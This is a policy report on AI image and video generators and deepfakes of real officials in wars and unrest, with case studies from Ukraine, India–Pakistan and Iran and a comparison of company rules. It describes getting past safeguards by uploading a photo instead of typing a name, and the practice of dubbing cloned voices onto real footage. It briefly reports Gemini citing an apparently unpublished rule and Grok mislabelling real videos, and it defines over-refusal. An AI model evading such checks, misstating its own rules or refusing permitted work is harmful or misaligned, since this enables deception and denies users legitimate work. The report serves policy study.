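# How image and video generators should handle realistic depictions of real officials in conflict zones

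## What the generators can do and why officials in conflict are a special case

AI image and video generators make new pictures or film clips from a written description, an uploaded picture or both, and the newer video systems add speech. Developers train them on very large collections of captioned pictures and footage. From these, a model learns what tends to go with a caption, such as what a dog, a press briefing or a particular prime minister looks like. OpenAI, Google and ByteDance run their systems as online services. Other companies, including Lightricks and Tencent, publish models that anyone can download and run.

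An output is photorealistic if it can pass for a real photograph or recording. A shaky phone video of a minister leaving a building is photorealistic, but a cartoon of the same minister is not, even if it is a good likeness. A deepfake is a photorealistic image, video or voice recording, made or altered by AI, of a real person doing or saying something they did not. For example, in a clip that circulated in November 2026, India's defence minister, Rajnath Singh, seemed to say that morale in the Indian Army was low. Anika K (2026), in *Video of Rajnath Singh Talking About 'Low Morale' in Indian Army*, traced the clip to a genuine video of Singh wishing soldiers in Sikkim a happy Diwali.

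Singh is an official, which here means a real, living person who holds political or military office, at any level from head of state to regional commander. A conflict zone is a place with active armed conflict or communal violence, plus the countries that are party to the conflict, so in March 2022 the term covered Russia as well as Ukraine. Communal violence is violence between religious, ethnic or other groups within a society, such as rioting between Hindus and Muslims in an Indian city.

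### How a likeness gets into an output

The simplest way to generate a real official's likeness is to type the person's name. This probably works, according to Kramer, Jones and colleagues (2025) in *AI-generated images of familiar faces are indistinguishable from real photographs*, because many of the faces online belong to famous people, so a model trained on captioned pictures may learn enough about one person's face to draw it on request. If so, the method should work better for a president than for a regional commander with only a dozen captioned photographs online.

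A company can intercept a typed name fairly easily because it appears in the prompt's text. In 2023, OpenAI had ChatGPT rewrite users' prompts, including by removing public figures' names, before they reached its image model, according to OpenAI's *DALL·E 3 System Card*. By March 2025, the company had changed its approach. The developer Simon Willison highlighted a passage in which OpenAI said that its new generator could often depict a public figure "based solely on a text prompt" and that it would not block adult public figures at launch.

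A user who uploads a photograph of someone doesn't need to name them. The image generator that OpenAI released that month could transform uploaded pictures, according to OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT‑4o System Card* (2025), and video generators can use a photograph as the first frame of a clip. When Kramer and colleagues were preparing their experiment, ChatGPT refused to draw celebrities they named, so they uploaded a photograph of each celebrity without the name and asked for a new picture of the same person in another pose. This usually worked, but ChatGPT still refused for a few people, including Tom Hanks, and the researchers replaced them with others. A filter on names therefore does little to protect an official whose portrait is on a ministry website.

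A video of an official speaking also needs a voice. Users can clone the voice with a separate program and give the video generator the sound file. ElevenLabs' *Creatify Aurora 2.0* page advertises a tool that turns a single photo and an audio clip into a high-definition video of a talking figure, up to 59 seconds long. Other systems generate speech and picture together. OpenAI's Sora 2, announced in *Sora 2 is here* (2025), did this until the company withdrew it in April 2026.

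In February 2026, Pan Tianhong, who founded the media outlet MediaStorm, uploaded a photograph of his face to ByteDance's Seedance 2.0. The resulting video had a voice nearly identical to his, though he had supplied no recording (TechNode, *ByteDance suspends Seedance 2.0 feature that turns facial photos into personal voices*, 2026). A plausible explanation is that the training data included footage of Pan speaking. If so, ministers are more exposed than he was, because broadcasters have recorded them for years. ByteDance suspended the feature, and Sixth Tone reported that the system then blocked uploads of celebrity faces and made users verify their identity before depicting themselves.

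Restrictions like these produce refusals, in which the system declines a request or withholds the finished image or video. If someone asks for a news photograph of a named general handing over his pistol, the system refuses whether it declines at the start or makes the picture and then blocks it before the user sees it. Over-refusal is refusing a request that the provider's own policy allows. For example, if the policy permits caricature, refusing a cartoonist's request for an ink drawing of a defence minister juggling missiles is over-refusal.

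### Why the combination is special

A deepfake of an official can do wider harm than one of a film star, which mostly harms the star and the people deceived by the advertisement, because an official's words can move troops and commit a state. *Deepfakes and International Conflict* (Byman, Gao and colleagues, 2023) describes several ways an adversary could exploit this. A fabricated commander could order a retreat. A fabricated leader could "reveal" an invasion plan that the other side would have to pre-empt, or divide the ranks by mocking his own dead soldiers. In July 2026, a fake of this last kind had India's Chief of Defence Staff announcing that 30,000 soldiers had resigned (Prokerala, *Jantar Mantar protests*, 2026).

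None of this requires AI in principle. Byman and colleagues recall that several Gulf states began a confrontation with Qatar in 2017 after hackers spread invented quotations from its emir. AI lets nearly anyone add the official's face and voice at low cost.

Deepfakes can also do harm by making people doubt real videos. Soldiers who have learned that a video of their president could be fake may ignore a real order. Byman and colleagues cite Gabon, where the president gave a stilted, expressionless address that some people took for a deepfake, though he may have been ill. Before anyone settled the question, his critics began to doubt that he could rule, and the military attempted a coup.

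People in a war or a riot are badly placed to judge whether such a depiction is real. They are frightened, the claim is often one they already half expect, and they cannot check with the ministry. Reporters may also hold back for fear of being fooled. The damage comes early. *What you see is not what you get anymore* notes that a faked photograph of an explosion near the Pentagon briefly unsettled financial markets, even though it showed no official. A fake order to abandon a position works if troops believe it just long enough to leave. An Indian official quoted in *Deepfake Threat* (2026) said of such videos, "The longer it remains on social media, the greater the damage it can cause."

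Keeping officials' faces out of generators altogether, even if only in wartime, would create a problem for satirists, reporters and teachers. Officials are the people they most need to depict, especially during a war. Twomey, Ching and colleagues (2023), in *Do deepfake videos undermine our epistemic trust?*, catalogued the AI videos from the first months of the Russian invasion of Ukraine and found many plain parodies, such as videos of Vladimir Putin and Volodymyr Zelensky dancing or edited into Hollywood scenes.

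One item in their catalogue is harder to classify. In April 2022 the Ukrainian government and Reface, a Ukrainian AI company, released a video of a synthetic Putin walking around Mariupol and describing his army's war crimes. Viewers could tell from the title that the confession was imagined, but without that title the same footage is a fabricated statement by a head of state at war.

### The Zelensky surrender video of March 2022

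Ukraine warned the public before the first well-known deepfake of an official in a war appeared. On 2 March 2022, a week into the invasion, its Land Forces told people on Facebook to expect manipulated videos of Zelensky announcing a surrender.

On 16 March 2022 hackers broke into the television channel Ukraine 24 and changed its news ticker to show a fake message from Zelensky, telling Ukrainians to give up their weapons and claiming that he had failed to take the Donbas and had fled Kyiv, according to DFRLab's *Russian War Report* (2022). The same day a pro-Kremlin Telegram channel reported that hackers had put a video of Zelensky with a similar message on Ukrainian websites, and shared a copy. The file's metadata dated it to two hours before the upload. Accounts on the Russian network VKontakte spread the video, and one copy on Twitter drew more than 120,000 views, according to Holroyd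 and Olorunselu's *Deepfake Zelenskyy surrender video is the 'first intentionally used' in Ukraine war* (2022).

The rebuttal was quick. Ukraine 24 posted that "enemy hackers" had taken over its ticker and the website of its sister outlet Today, according to a translation in Snopes' *Bad Deepfake of Zelenskyy Shared on Ukraine News Site in Reported Hack* (2022). Minutes later Zelensky released a video calling the affair a childish provocation, according to the Wired account quoted by Mind Matters (2022). Meta and YouTube took the deepfake down, and Twitter removed copies that broke its rules on deceptive synthetic media. Nobody has proved who made the deepfake. Twomey and colleagues (2023) found no significant evidence that the Russian government was involved, though much of the press assumed it was.

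John Scott-Railton of the research group Citizen Lab explained the failure to Fortune (2022): "The deepfake wasn't convincing, and he could reply fast." Ukrainians mocked the picture and the sound. Sam Gregory of the human rights group Witness, interviewed by Holroyd and Olorunselu, also credited the advance warning, or "pre-bunking".

A single case cannot show which of these factors mattered most, and not all of them will apply to the next one. The poor quality was specific to 2022. The warning and the fast reply were possible because the target was a president with a press office, a huge following and weeks of notice. A regional commander whom few people would recognize has none of these advantages.

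The hack also deserves more attention than it usually gets, because people normally judge a video by its source, as Twomey and colleagues point out, and this one came from a Ukrainian news outlet. A better forgery might have fooled people for that reason. Even Zelensky's denial did not convince everyone. DFRLab found commenters in Russia speculating that he had posted the surrender in desperation and then changed his mind.

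Pre-bunking has a drawback too, because it can lead people to doubt real footage. Twomey and colleagues collected 4,869 tweets about deepfakes and the war and found that much of the misinformation in them consisted of people calling real footage fake. They also cite an experiment in which training people to spot deepfakes lowered their ability to recognise genuine media by 9%. Such doubt increases the liar's dividend, the advantage a person gains by dismissing real footage as fake.

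### How far realism has come since

In January 2023 Byman and colleagues described a research system that could make a target appear to say things they had never said. It needed the target's headshot and a recording of their voice, a 15-to-20-minute video of someone acting the part, several hours of training, and hardware costing perhaps $10,000. Three years later Seedance 2.0 produced a multi-shot sequence with sound within 60 seconds.

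Shykula, Yermakov and colleagues (2026) provide the best evidence, in *DF26*, on whether generated videos fool people in a setting like an official's address. They took 271 real clips of single speakers (at podiums, in studios, talking to a webcam), wrote a description of each, and used seven recent generators to produce matching fakes. An estimated 118 volunteers, mostly students at technical universities, judged silent five-second clips. The volunteers identified 52.6% of the new fakes, compared with 74.5% and 69.8% of the fakes in two collections of mostly older-style face manipulations.

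Shykula and colleagues call 52.6% near chance, which slightly understates how well the volunteers did. The volunteers wrongly flagged only 24.0% of the real clips, so overall they had some ability to tell real from fake. But they could not distinguish real footage from the fakes that LTX 2.3, a downloadable model, made from the first frame of a real video. They flagged 25.2% of those fakes, almost exactly the rate at which they flagged real footage. Nine published detectors were also unreliable, scoring between 44 and 70 on the whole collection, on a scale where 50 is guessing and 100 is perfect.

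*Synthetic Realities* (2026) offers contrary evidence on uploaded pictures. Its 87 participants recognised 79% of the clips animated from an image as AI-generated, but only 43% of those made from text alone. The experiment used 18 AI clips drawn from historical, film and nature scenes, and its generators included an earlier LTX model. *DF26* is a closer match for talking heads, but its evidence on podium speeches comes only from downloadable models, because it left official statements out of its tests of commercial services to avoid breaking the platform's terms.

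Knowing a face well does not help people much in spotting synthetic pictures of it. In Kramer and colleagues' celebrity experiment, 115 people scored 52% overall, no better than guessing, and those most familiar with a celebrity were, if anything, slightly worse at spotting the synthetic pictures. Showing two genuine photographs alongside the test picture raised the score to 58%.

Cloned voices can also be convincing. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) cites a study in which listeners mistook them for the real speaker 80% of the time, but it adds that fakes combining video, sound and text appear easier to detect than sound or text alone. So the silent clips in *DF26* may overstate how convincing a full speech would be. OpenAI acknowledged in its *ChatGPT Images 2.5 System Card* (September 2026) that the model's "heightened realism" could, without safeguards, allow more convincing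 deepfakes, including political ones.

### Who can intervene

The company that makes the generator can refuse a request before any file exists. It sees the user's words and uploaded pictures but can only guess where the result will go. The platform that carries the file, such as Facebook or Telegram, sees the caption and the audience and can label or remove the post, but usually after people have seen it. The state knows whether the order was real, and it can warn the public, deny the forgery and pass laws that bind companies and platforms. But it is a party to the conflict, and Byman and colleagues expect even democratic governments to feel strong incentives to make deepfakes of their enemies.

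In 2022 the platforms and the Ukrainian state handled the response. From here on, this report focuses mainly on the generator company, because only it can act before a deepfake exists, and because when it wrongly refuses a request, the public has nothing to inspect. But no company could have refused to make the clips that viewers in *DF26* could not tell from real footage, because the researchers generated them with a model on their own hardware, at about three minutes a clip.

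## Fabricated footage of officials in recent wars and unrest

In most of the deepfakes described below, which circulated in 2025 and 2026, the official appears to admit something damaging, such as lost aircraft, hidden casualties or corruption. Fact-checkers often find the original footage within days, and platforms show view counts for each copy, but neither shows whether anyone believed the fake or acted on it.

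### False confessions

India and Pakistan made conflicting claims about aircraft losses during their conflict of 7 to 10 May 2025, which Indians usually call Operation Sindoor. On 8 May a video spread in which Lieutenant General Ahmed Sharif Chaudhry, the chief spokesman of Pakistan's armed forces, appeared to admit losing two JF-17 fighter jets. The transcript in The Quint's *AI-Manipulated Clip Viral as Pakistan Confirming Shooting Down of JF-17 by India* shows him switching from English to Urdu. Indian accounts shared the video just after he had given a real news conference, according to The Express Tribune's *No, DG ISPR did not admit loss of JF-17 jets*. An X user flagged it as apparently AI-altered the same day, and on 9 May Chatterjee (2025) reported in *Video Of Pakistan Admitting To Losing Two Fighter Jets Is A Deepfake* that the voice was synthetic.

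Three Indian outlets, The Times of India, The Statesman and the Free Press Journal, reported the admission as fact, according to Alt News' *News outlets first publish then delete reports based on fake video*. The Times of India later rewrote its story at the same web address, and the other two took theirs down. This is the best evidence in any of these cases that a deepfake of an official deceived people. Those people were journalists, whose job is to check, and they were on the side that wanted the news to be true.

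The number of shares is much weaker evidence that people believed the video. On the day it appeared, an Indian account called The Jaipur Dialogues told its followers to amplify any news that damaged Pakistan, "true or false", and to bury news that harmed India (quoted in Global Voices' *Guns, gags and trolls* (2025)). Someone following that advice may share a fake without believing it.

After the fighting stopped, pro-Pakistani accounts spread a long series of fakes of Indian commanders. General Upendra Dwivedi, then army chief, appeared in at least seven. In one, someone had added lines to a real speech he gave on 26 July 2025, so that he seemed to admit losing more than 250 soldiers and to say that Pakistan had tracked Indian troops with Chinese satellites. The fact-check unit of the Press Information Bureau (PIB), the Indian government's press office, called the clip a deepfake on 29 July,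 according to Factly.

Fake videos appeared more quickly the next month. On Saturday 9 August, the head of the air force, A.P. Singh, announced that India had shot down at least five Pakistani fighters in May. By Monday, an X channel had posted a fake video of him admitting the loss of six Indian jets and a drone, and PIB had rebutted it, according to The Week's *Did India lose 6 jets and a Heron UAV during Operation Sindoor?* (2025). A 40-second clip of Dwivedi admitting the loss of six jets and 250 soldiers also appeared that Monday. The Pakistani newspaper Dawn found Pakistani users sharing it on X and TikTok and reported that it was fake. PIB had also called it fake by Tuesday, according to The Week's *Deepfake alert!* (2025).

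A real speech by a general probably helps a forger because it supplies fresh footage and because anyone who checks whether the general spoke that week will find that he did.

Later fakes of Dwivedi showed him making different admissions. In a September clip, he admitted the loss of four French-made Rafale jets, according to Dawn. In a January 2026 clip, he said that India needed 50 years to catch up with its rivals' military technology, according to Asianet Newsable's *Deepfake Video of Indian Army Chief Spread by Pakistani Propaganda Accounts* (2026). After he left the post, another clip showed him resigning in protest because the army was taking the blame for the government's decision to hide casualties (The Quint). Forgers also impersonated civilian officials. A fake video from September 2025 showed the home minister, Amit Shah, asking for the prime minister's resignation over the May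 fighting, according to OECD's *AI-Generated Deepfake Video Falsely Attributes Statements to Indian Home Minister* (2025).

The most dangerous clip in the series may be one from March 2026, because it could have drawn India into a war between other countries. In it, a fake Dwivedi admitted that India had given the United States the position of an Iranian warship, which American forces then sank. On 9 March PIB warned about a deepfake of Dwivedi and denied rumours that India's navy had helped to attack an Iranian ship (IANS's *PIB Fact Check flags AI-generated deepfake video of Army Chief*). Three weeks later the Chinese-language Factcheck Lab (2026) was still explaining that the footage came from an interview with the Indian outlet Firstpost, in which Dwivedi had said no such thing. Iran does not appear to have reacted to the clip.

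Some fabricated confessions resemble real ones. In June 2025, Anil Chauhan, then India's Chief of Defence Staff and most senior military officer, acknowledged that India had lost some jets, though he rejected Pakistan's figure of six. A later deepfake showed him talking about jet losses again. A viewer who half remembered the real interview would have had good reason to find the fake plausible. BOOM, an Indian fact-checking outlet, identified it partly because a microphone briefly floats in mid-air.

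The generator used to make these clips is unknown, but the method is clearer. In case after case, the forger kept real footage and replaced the words. BOOM found an AI voice laid over the original film of Dwivedi in the August clip, and Factcheck Lab noticed that his mouth moved differently in the March one. A forger can do this with a cloned voice and a tool that adjusts the lips, without asking a generator for a picture of a general, so a company that only screens requests for new pictures would have missed these fakes.

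Ukrainian leaders have faced the same kind of fake. Russian media and Telegram channels circulated a video in which the commander-in-chief, Oleksandr Syrskyi, and the president's then chief of staff, Andriy Yermak, appeared to complain that a US senator took kickbacks from Ukraine but could not deliver enough weapons for them to profit from. The video was presented as the work of a Turkish outlet, according to Ukrinform's *Deepfake from Turkey*. Ukrinform is Ukraine's state news agency and so not neutral, but its accusation fits a wider pattern. Maitland and Lee (2025), of the ratings company NewsGuard, describe a Russian operation known as Storm-1516 that uses deepfakes and other methods to accuse Ukraine of corruption. They report that the operation's false claims, across all its methods, often reach millions of views.

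### Lost morale

In July 2026, students across India were protesting over a leaked medical-school entrance exam. A fake video of General N.S. Raja Subramani, Chauhan's successor, linked those protests to the army. In it, he appeared to say that more than 30,000 soldiers had resigned because police had beaten their children with sticks at a protest site in Delhi, and to ask the prime minister to make the education minister step down. "Otherwise, our armed forces will be divided," he appeared to add, as quoted by Prokerala. In the original video, he was inviting people to a football tournament. PIB published that video with its denial on 25 July.

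The day before, Indian intelligence officials had said that nearly 20 videos were circulating of men in uniforms without name tags or insignia criticising the government, according to *Intelligence Agencies Warn of Deepfake Campaign Targeting Army Amid CJP Protests* (2026). The posters deleted each clip after it had spread for a few hours, which made the source harder to trace. Officials feared violence and suspected foreign involvement, but there is no sign that anyone rioted, resigned or disobeyed an order because of a video.

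A cruder fake from November 2026 showed the defence minister, Rajnath Singh, telling soldiers that "our morale is also very low" and promising that better days would come. Singh gave his real address on 8 November, and by 12 November both the army's fact-checking unit and Anika K had rebutted the fake.

A week earlier, a fabricated clip had shown Lieutenant General Manoj Kumar Katiyar warning that China had advanced about 25 kilometres into India. Katiyar had retired in the spring, so he was no longer an official in the sense used here. But the people who shared the clip dated it to February, when he still led India's Western Command, according to Anika K (2026) in *No, Former Lt Gen Manoj Kumar Didn't Issue Warning About Arunachal Pradesh*. A safeguard that covered only current office-holders would miss a forgery like this, even though viewers would think they were hearing a serving commander.

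Much of the fabricated material aimed at morale in Ukraine does not depict officials. In May 2026, a Facebook page posted a video of an AI-generated soldier who said he had not been home for two years and wondered whether his sacrifice was necessary. It drew more than 915,000 views, according to Euromaidan Press. Videos of invented Polish soldiers speaking against Ukraine drew 300,000 views, according to Kyiv Post's *Russian AI Deepfakes Posing as Polish Soldiers Rack Up 300,000 Views* (2026). Invented soldiers are useful to propagandists because no ministry can release original footage to expose the fake, and no real person can deny having said the words.

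*"Draft-dodgers" and "people-hunters"* (Korabelov.info) reports the largest figure in this area, 138.3 million views for content on Facebook, TikTok and other pages that platforms blocked after Ukrainian researchers reported them in early 2026. We can learn little about deepfakes from this total, because it covers everything on those pages and the researchers were studying hostile material on mobilisation in general, including posts by bots and paid writers. Nobody seems to have run a convincing test of the effect on morale, which would compare something like enlistment or desertion among people who had and had not seen the videos.

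### Insults to a group

Fabricated footage can also show an official expressing contempt for part of the population. One deepfake showed Ruslan Stefanchuk, the speaker of Ukraine's parliament, announcing that only families with men in the armed forces would get heating, and that the wives of draft dodgers should "keep warm from their husbands". It circulated on Telegram, Facebook, X and Instagram, according to Ukrinform's *Russian fake news*.

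In another, from 2026, a regional official in Chernivtsi announced benefits for migrants, which fed a story that foreigners were replacing Ukrainians. Ukrinform's *Russian disinformation claims Ukraine preparing migrant benefits to 'replace' population* points out that the forgers got his surname and post wrong. Few people can recognise a regional official, so fewer will notice a fake, but forgers may also know too little about him to get such details right.

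These fakes could feed hostility between groups, but neither appeared during a riot. The closest case is a fake video from November 2025, in which Dwivedi announced that Sonam Wangchuk, an Indian activist then in detention, had died in custody. Such news could easily bring his supporters onto the streets. The OECD, an intergovernmental organisation, classed the video as actual harm in its AI incident monitor because the false claim was spreading and could inflame tensions (OECD's *AI-Generated Deepfake Video Targets Indian Army Chief, Spreads Misinformation* (2025)). That is a looser test than showing that anyone was hurt.

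A fabricated video of a minister insulting a religion could worsen communal violence when mobs are already in the street. The evidence for this danger is more reasoning than documented cases. The reasoning is sound enough, and the lack of cases is not very reassuring because such fakes may go unnoticed. Fakes in a war between states get noticed because each government has a press office with a strong motive to expose them. During a riot, there may be nobody with both the motive and the means to do this, particularly if the video spreads through private messages in a language that few fact-checkers understand.

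### False surrenders and false orders

In August 2026, pro-Kremlin Telegram channels circulated deepfakes of two Ukrainian lawmakers appearing to call for surrender and peace talks. The clips drew about 130,000 views in two weeks, according to NewsGuard research summarized in gen-ai.news' *Pro-Kremlin deepfakes put surrender rhetoric in the mouths of Ukrainian lawmakers* (2026). The summary does not name the lawmakers or the generator, and it includes no evidence that the clips changed viewers' minds.

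The two politicians were members of parliament, who cannot order anyone to surrender, so even a viewer who fully believed the footage would have concluded only that they wanted to negotiate. The 2022 fake of Zelensky was more dangerous in principle because he commands the armed forces. DFRLab's *AI tools usage for disinformation in the war in Ukraine* (2024) recounts that pro-Kremlin channels boasted that the fake had made some Ukrainian troops surrender, but the channels had an obvious motive to say so, and nothing else supports the claim.

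Propagandists can also fake surrenders and territorial gains. In late 2025, AI videos on TikTok showed Ukrainian soldiers surrendering en masse near Pokrovsk, according to UNN's *A wave of fake AI videos about Ukrainian soldiers 'surrendering'*. The next summer, Russian sources posted at least 35 videos, apparently altered with AI, of soldiers raising flags over disputed places, according to ISW's *Russia is integrating AI models into its cognitive warfare campaign against Ukraine*. In one, the soldier has impossible proportions and then vanishes. In November, the Financial Times reported that Russian military units were faking the capture of towns (The New Voice of Ukraine's *Russian military generates AI deepfakes to claim territorial gains in Ukraine* (2026)).

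Apart from the Zelensky video, none of these fakes shows a commander giving orders to his troops. Discussions of deepfakes and war often focus on false orders, though this is the threat with the least evidence. One likely reason is that soldiers get their orders by radio or in person from their officers, rather than from videos on X. An army deceived by a fake order would also have good reason not to disclose it. The threat is probably greater for militias and crowds, who often take their cues from social media.

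### How large a part officials played in the Iran war

The United States and Israel attacked Iran on 28 February 2026. Over the next two weeks, Stuart Thompson and Alexander Cardia of the New York Times identified more than 110 different AI-generated images and videos about the war. The opening of their article, reposted in Art of the Prank's *You Say You Want a Revolution*, lists explosions in Tel Aviv, ruined streets, Iranians in mourning, American ships under fire and protests by nonexistent soldiers. The list includes no ministers or generals. Although it is not a breakdown by type, it strongly suggests that destruction was the main subject and that fakes of officials were a small minority.

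The audiences were also larger. One video of missiles falling on Tel Aviv had 20 million views (Schonauer, 2026, *A.I. Videos Distort Damage From Iranian Strikes*), about 150 times as many as the two Ukrainian lawmakers drew. A policy that kept officials' faces out of generators would have blocked almost none of this material.

Professional editors accepted some of the war's fake pictures. Der Spiegel removed several images that were very likely AI-generated, and other German outlets had used material from the same agency, SalamPix (The Decoder's *AI-generated war footage is going viral while real satellite imagery disappears*). The largest Dutch news agency took down roughly 1,000 photographs related to Iran, according to DW. It did so as a precaution against a supplier, so the figure is not a count of fakes. People had altered some of the suspect pictures by hand, and others may well have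 been genuine.

Officials mattered more as publishers of fabricated imagery than as its subjects. Iran's government released AI-generated imagery through state-affiliated channels, according to Tuquero (2026), and the regime-aligned Tehran Times published a doctored satellite image of a wrecked American radar station in Qatar. President Trump posted an AI-generated video of a US attack on Kharg Island, Iran's main oil export terminal, that had not happened. The OECD's monitor classified the video as a hazard because it could have led to escalation but nobody had reported actual harm (OECD's *AI-Generated Video of False Military Attack on Iran's Kharg Island*).

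Any rule based on likeness is hard to apply to the Kharg video, because a request for bombs falling on an oil terminal includes no real person. The clip became a threat by one state against another only when the president posted it, and by then the company that made the generator had no control over how the clip was used.

At a pro-government rally in Tehran on 6 April, a woman held up her phone to display an AI-generated image of the new Supreme Leader, Mojtaba Khamenei, in a Revolutionary Guard uniform. A news photograph of her illustrates a Brookings analysis of the war's AI content. The image probably fooled nobody. It was a portrait for supporters to wave, and they didn't need to believe it was a real photograph.

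### The liar's dividend

During the Iran war, Grok, the chatbot built into X, labelled videos of Israel's prime minister, Benjamin Netanyahu, as deepfakes, which fed rumours about where he was. Amateur investigators used detection software to "prove" that authentic images were fake. During the shorter war of June 2025, some people had likewise insisted that a real photograph of a body in the rubble in Tehran came from Syria (EDMO's *The First AI War*).

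Most of this is confusion. The liar's dividend, strictly speaking, requires someone who benefits from the doubt, and the nearest example in the Iran war is Trump. According to The Decoder, he called AI a "disinformation weapon" in Iran's hands and, without evidence, accused Western media of coordinating closely with Tehran. The first accusation was largely true, which helped the second seem credible. The head of the US broadcasting regulator then threatened to revoke broadcasters' licences over their coverage of the war.

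Researchers can measure how often people call footage fake more easily than what those people gain by it. On X, volunteers can write "Community Notes" that add context to misleading posts. Brookings found that more than 5,000 notes had mentioned AI since the war began. These made up about 8% of all notes written in the preceding two months, compared with 1.5% around the 2024 US election. Because a note that mentions AI may be wrong, the rise reflects some mixture of more fakes and more suspicion, and the data don't show how much of each.

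Some of the suspicion would probably exist without a war, since the volunteers in *DF26* also flagged about a quarter of the genuine clips as fake. But they knew they were looking for fakes, and no official was urging them to disbelieve anything, so the experiment cannot show how much a minister's denial would add to the suspicion.

Real footage may be easiest to dismiss as fake in India. The government has rebutted false confessions so often that viewers would expect a true one, leaked by a real officer, to be a deepfake. The videos of uniformed men from July 2026 already raise this problem. Intelligence officials suspect the clips are fabricated and point out that nobody can identify the speakers. But a real soldier who wanted to criticise the government without losing his job would also hide his identity by removing his name tag.

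## What the companies' rules allow

Most of the deepfakes described above would break the current written rules of OpenAI, Google and xAI. All three forbid deceptive impersonation of real people, though none has a separate rule for officials. They differ over requests that might be innocent, such as a request for a realistic video of a general at a podium, with no reason given. Each company's answer depends on whether it is mainly trying to prevent deception, the use of people's faces without their consent, or violent and hateful images.

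### The rules in late 2026

OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026), in force since 20 November, forbid using a person's likeness, including a photorealistic image or a voice, without consent "in ways that could confuse authenticity". A request breaks this clause only if the person hasn't consented and the result could be mistaken for something authentic. An ink caricature of a minister who never agreed to it doesn't break the clause, because nobody would take the drawing for a photograph. But a request can break it even if the user doesn't intend to deceive anyone.

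The same document bans impersonation, defamation, violence and election interference. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.0 System Card* (2026), the safety document for the image model released that April, also treats convincing political deepfakes as violations. OpenAI repeated this for the next model in September.

Uploads come under a stricter rule. OpenAI's *Service terms* (2026), updated on 13 November, forbid users from reproducing a person's likeness from an uploaded picture or video "without express consent and all necessary rights". The rule has no exception for drawings. Read literally, it lets a cartoonist ask for a caricature of the defence minister by name, but not upload a press photograph of him as a reference.

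OpenAI's terms also cover a tool that creates synthetic voices from written descriptions. Customers may not use it to copy a real person's voice without express consent, and they must disclose that the speech is AI-generated. If the forgers who put new words into real footage of Indian generals had used OpenAI's tools, they would have broken its rules on both faces and voices.

Google's *Generative AI Prohibited Use Policy* (last changed 17 December 2024) bars "impersonating an individual (living or dead) without explicit disclosure, in order to deceive". This clause allows a video that is labelled or that is not meant to deceive. Google also bans misleading claims about governmental or democratic processes, but only if the user means to deceive, and it bans content that facilitates or incites violence.

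Google may make exceptions for educational, documentary, scientific or artistic work, and for cases where the public benefit outweighs the harm. Search Engine Journal listed these exceptions among the changes in the December 2024 rewrite of its rules. They are discretionary, so a satirist or broadcaster is not entitled to one.

It is less clear whether Google requires consent. The policy mentions consent to the use of personal data only where the law requires it, but a help page on enforcement with the same title, *Generative AI Prohibited Use Policy*, gives using someone's image without their consent as an example of misuse. A realistic, openly labelled picture of a minister, made without the minister's consent, seems to comply with the policy but fit the help page's example of misuse. For video, Google's *Generate videos with Gemini Apps* adds that users must have rights to any images they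 upload.

Of the three companies, only Google has a rule that deals with information about a conflict. It appears in *Policy guidelines for the Gemini app*, an undated document about what Google's AI assistant should avoid producing. The assistant should not give out incorrect information that puts people in physical danger, such as "inaccurate news about ongoing violence". Google seems to have had answers to factual questions in mind, so it is uncertain whether the guideline applies to pictures that users request.

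Developers who build on Google's models face a blunter restriction. Google Cloud describes a filter on its Veo video model that rejects photorealistic depictions of a "prominent person", apparently unless Google has allowlisted the developer's project. It also describes an image filter that checks both the request and the output for photorealistic celebrities. These filters apply whether or not the depiction is deceptive, and the person's consent may not help. In a 2026 forum post, *Licensed celebrity likeness blocked by "prominent individuals" filter*, a developer complained that Google's newer video model had rejected photographs of an artist who had signed a licence.

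The consumer app also seems to have had a rule that Google did not publish. In 2025 Digital Camera World asked Gemini for a photograph of Donald Trump, and it refused, citing a policy against creating images of recognisable people. Google's Prohibited Use Policy contains no such ban, and Google's *Generate & edit images with Gemini Apps* only refers users to that policy. Gemini may have been following an internal instruction or may have invented the explanation, since chatbots do not reliably describe their own rules.

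xAI, which develops the Grok chatbot, now publishes its rules under the name SpaceXSI. SpaceXSI's *Acceptable Use Policy* (2026), in force since 14 August, prohibits "deceptively impersonating a real person". It also prohibits depicting someone in a defamatory manner or in a "false light", a term from American privacy law for giving the public a seriously misleading and offensive impression of a person. Users may not fabricate evidence, mislead others about their use of AI or strip out provenance data, meaning the metadata or watermark that shows a file was made by AI. SpaceXSI does not require consent for ordinary, non-sexual depictions, and it lists no exceptions for satire, news or art.

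| | OpenAI | Google | SpaceXSI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Date of rules | 13 and 20 November 2026 | 17 December 2024; Gemini guidelines undated | 14 August 2026 |
| Who is protected | Anyone | Anyone, "living or dead"; developer filters cover only prominent people | Any real person |
| Main test | No consent, and viewers could be confused | Undisclosed impersonation meant to deceive | Deceptive impersonation, defamation or false light |
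| Realistic depiction allowed by default | No, unless the person consents or confusion is unlikely | Yes in the policy; no under the developer filters | Yes |
| Does photorealism matter? | Yes for typed requests; no for uploads | Only in the developer filters | Not mentioned |
| Uploads and video | Express consent for any likeness made from an upload | User must have rights to uploaded images | No separate rule |
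| Satire and news | No general exception | Possible exceptions for documentary, artistic and educational work | No exception |
| War or unrest | General bans on violence and terrorism | "Inaccurate news about ongoing violence" | General bans on harming people and on terrorism |

OpenAI makes exceptions for particular partners, case by case. Its main example is national security and intelligence work, which otherwise needs the company's approval. A newspaper could presumably ask for an exception, but the policy gives no standing permission for journalism.

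Midjourney bans using its image generator for political campaigns and misinformation, according to *Synthetic Media and Deceptive Content Prohibition*, a page on ConductAtlas, a site that tracks companies' terms. The same page misquotes Google's policy, so it is a weak guide to Midjourney's exact wording. A ban on campaign images would do little about fake images of an army chief, who is not a candidate for office.

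ByteDance moved towards requiring consent when it restricted the use of faces in Seedance 2.0 in February 2026. The maker of a downloadable model such as Lightricks' LTX can write any of these rules into its licence, but it cannot refuse a request made on the user's own computer.

### How OpenAI changed its mind

OpenAI's rules have changed more visibly than its rivals'. With DALL·E, the company tried to block images of all public figures. In March 2025 it began allowing images of adult public figures by default, though those who objected could ask to go on an opt-out list. It would still try to block violent, hateful or erotic images of public figures, and realistic images of those who were minors. OpenAI said the change allowed educational, historical, satirical and political uses.

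Joanne Jang, who led work on model behaviour at OpenAI, gave a further reason in *Thoughts on setting policy for new AI capabilities* (2025). OpenAI did not want to judge who was "important enough" to deserve protection, so it let anyone its models could depict opt out. The company therefore did not have to define a public figure, but officials had to find out for themselves that the model could depict them and then ask OpenAI to stop.

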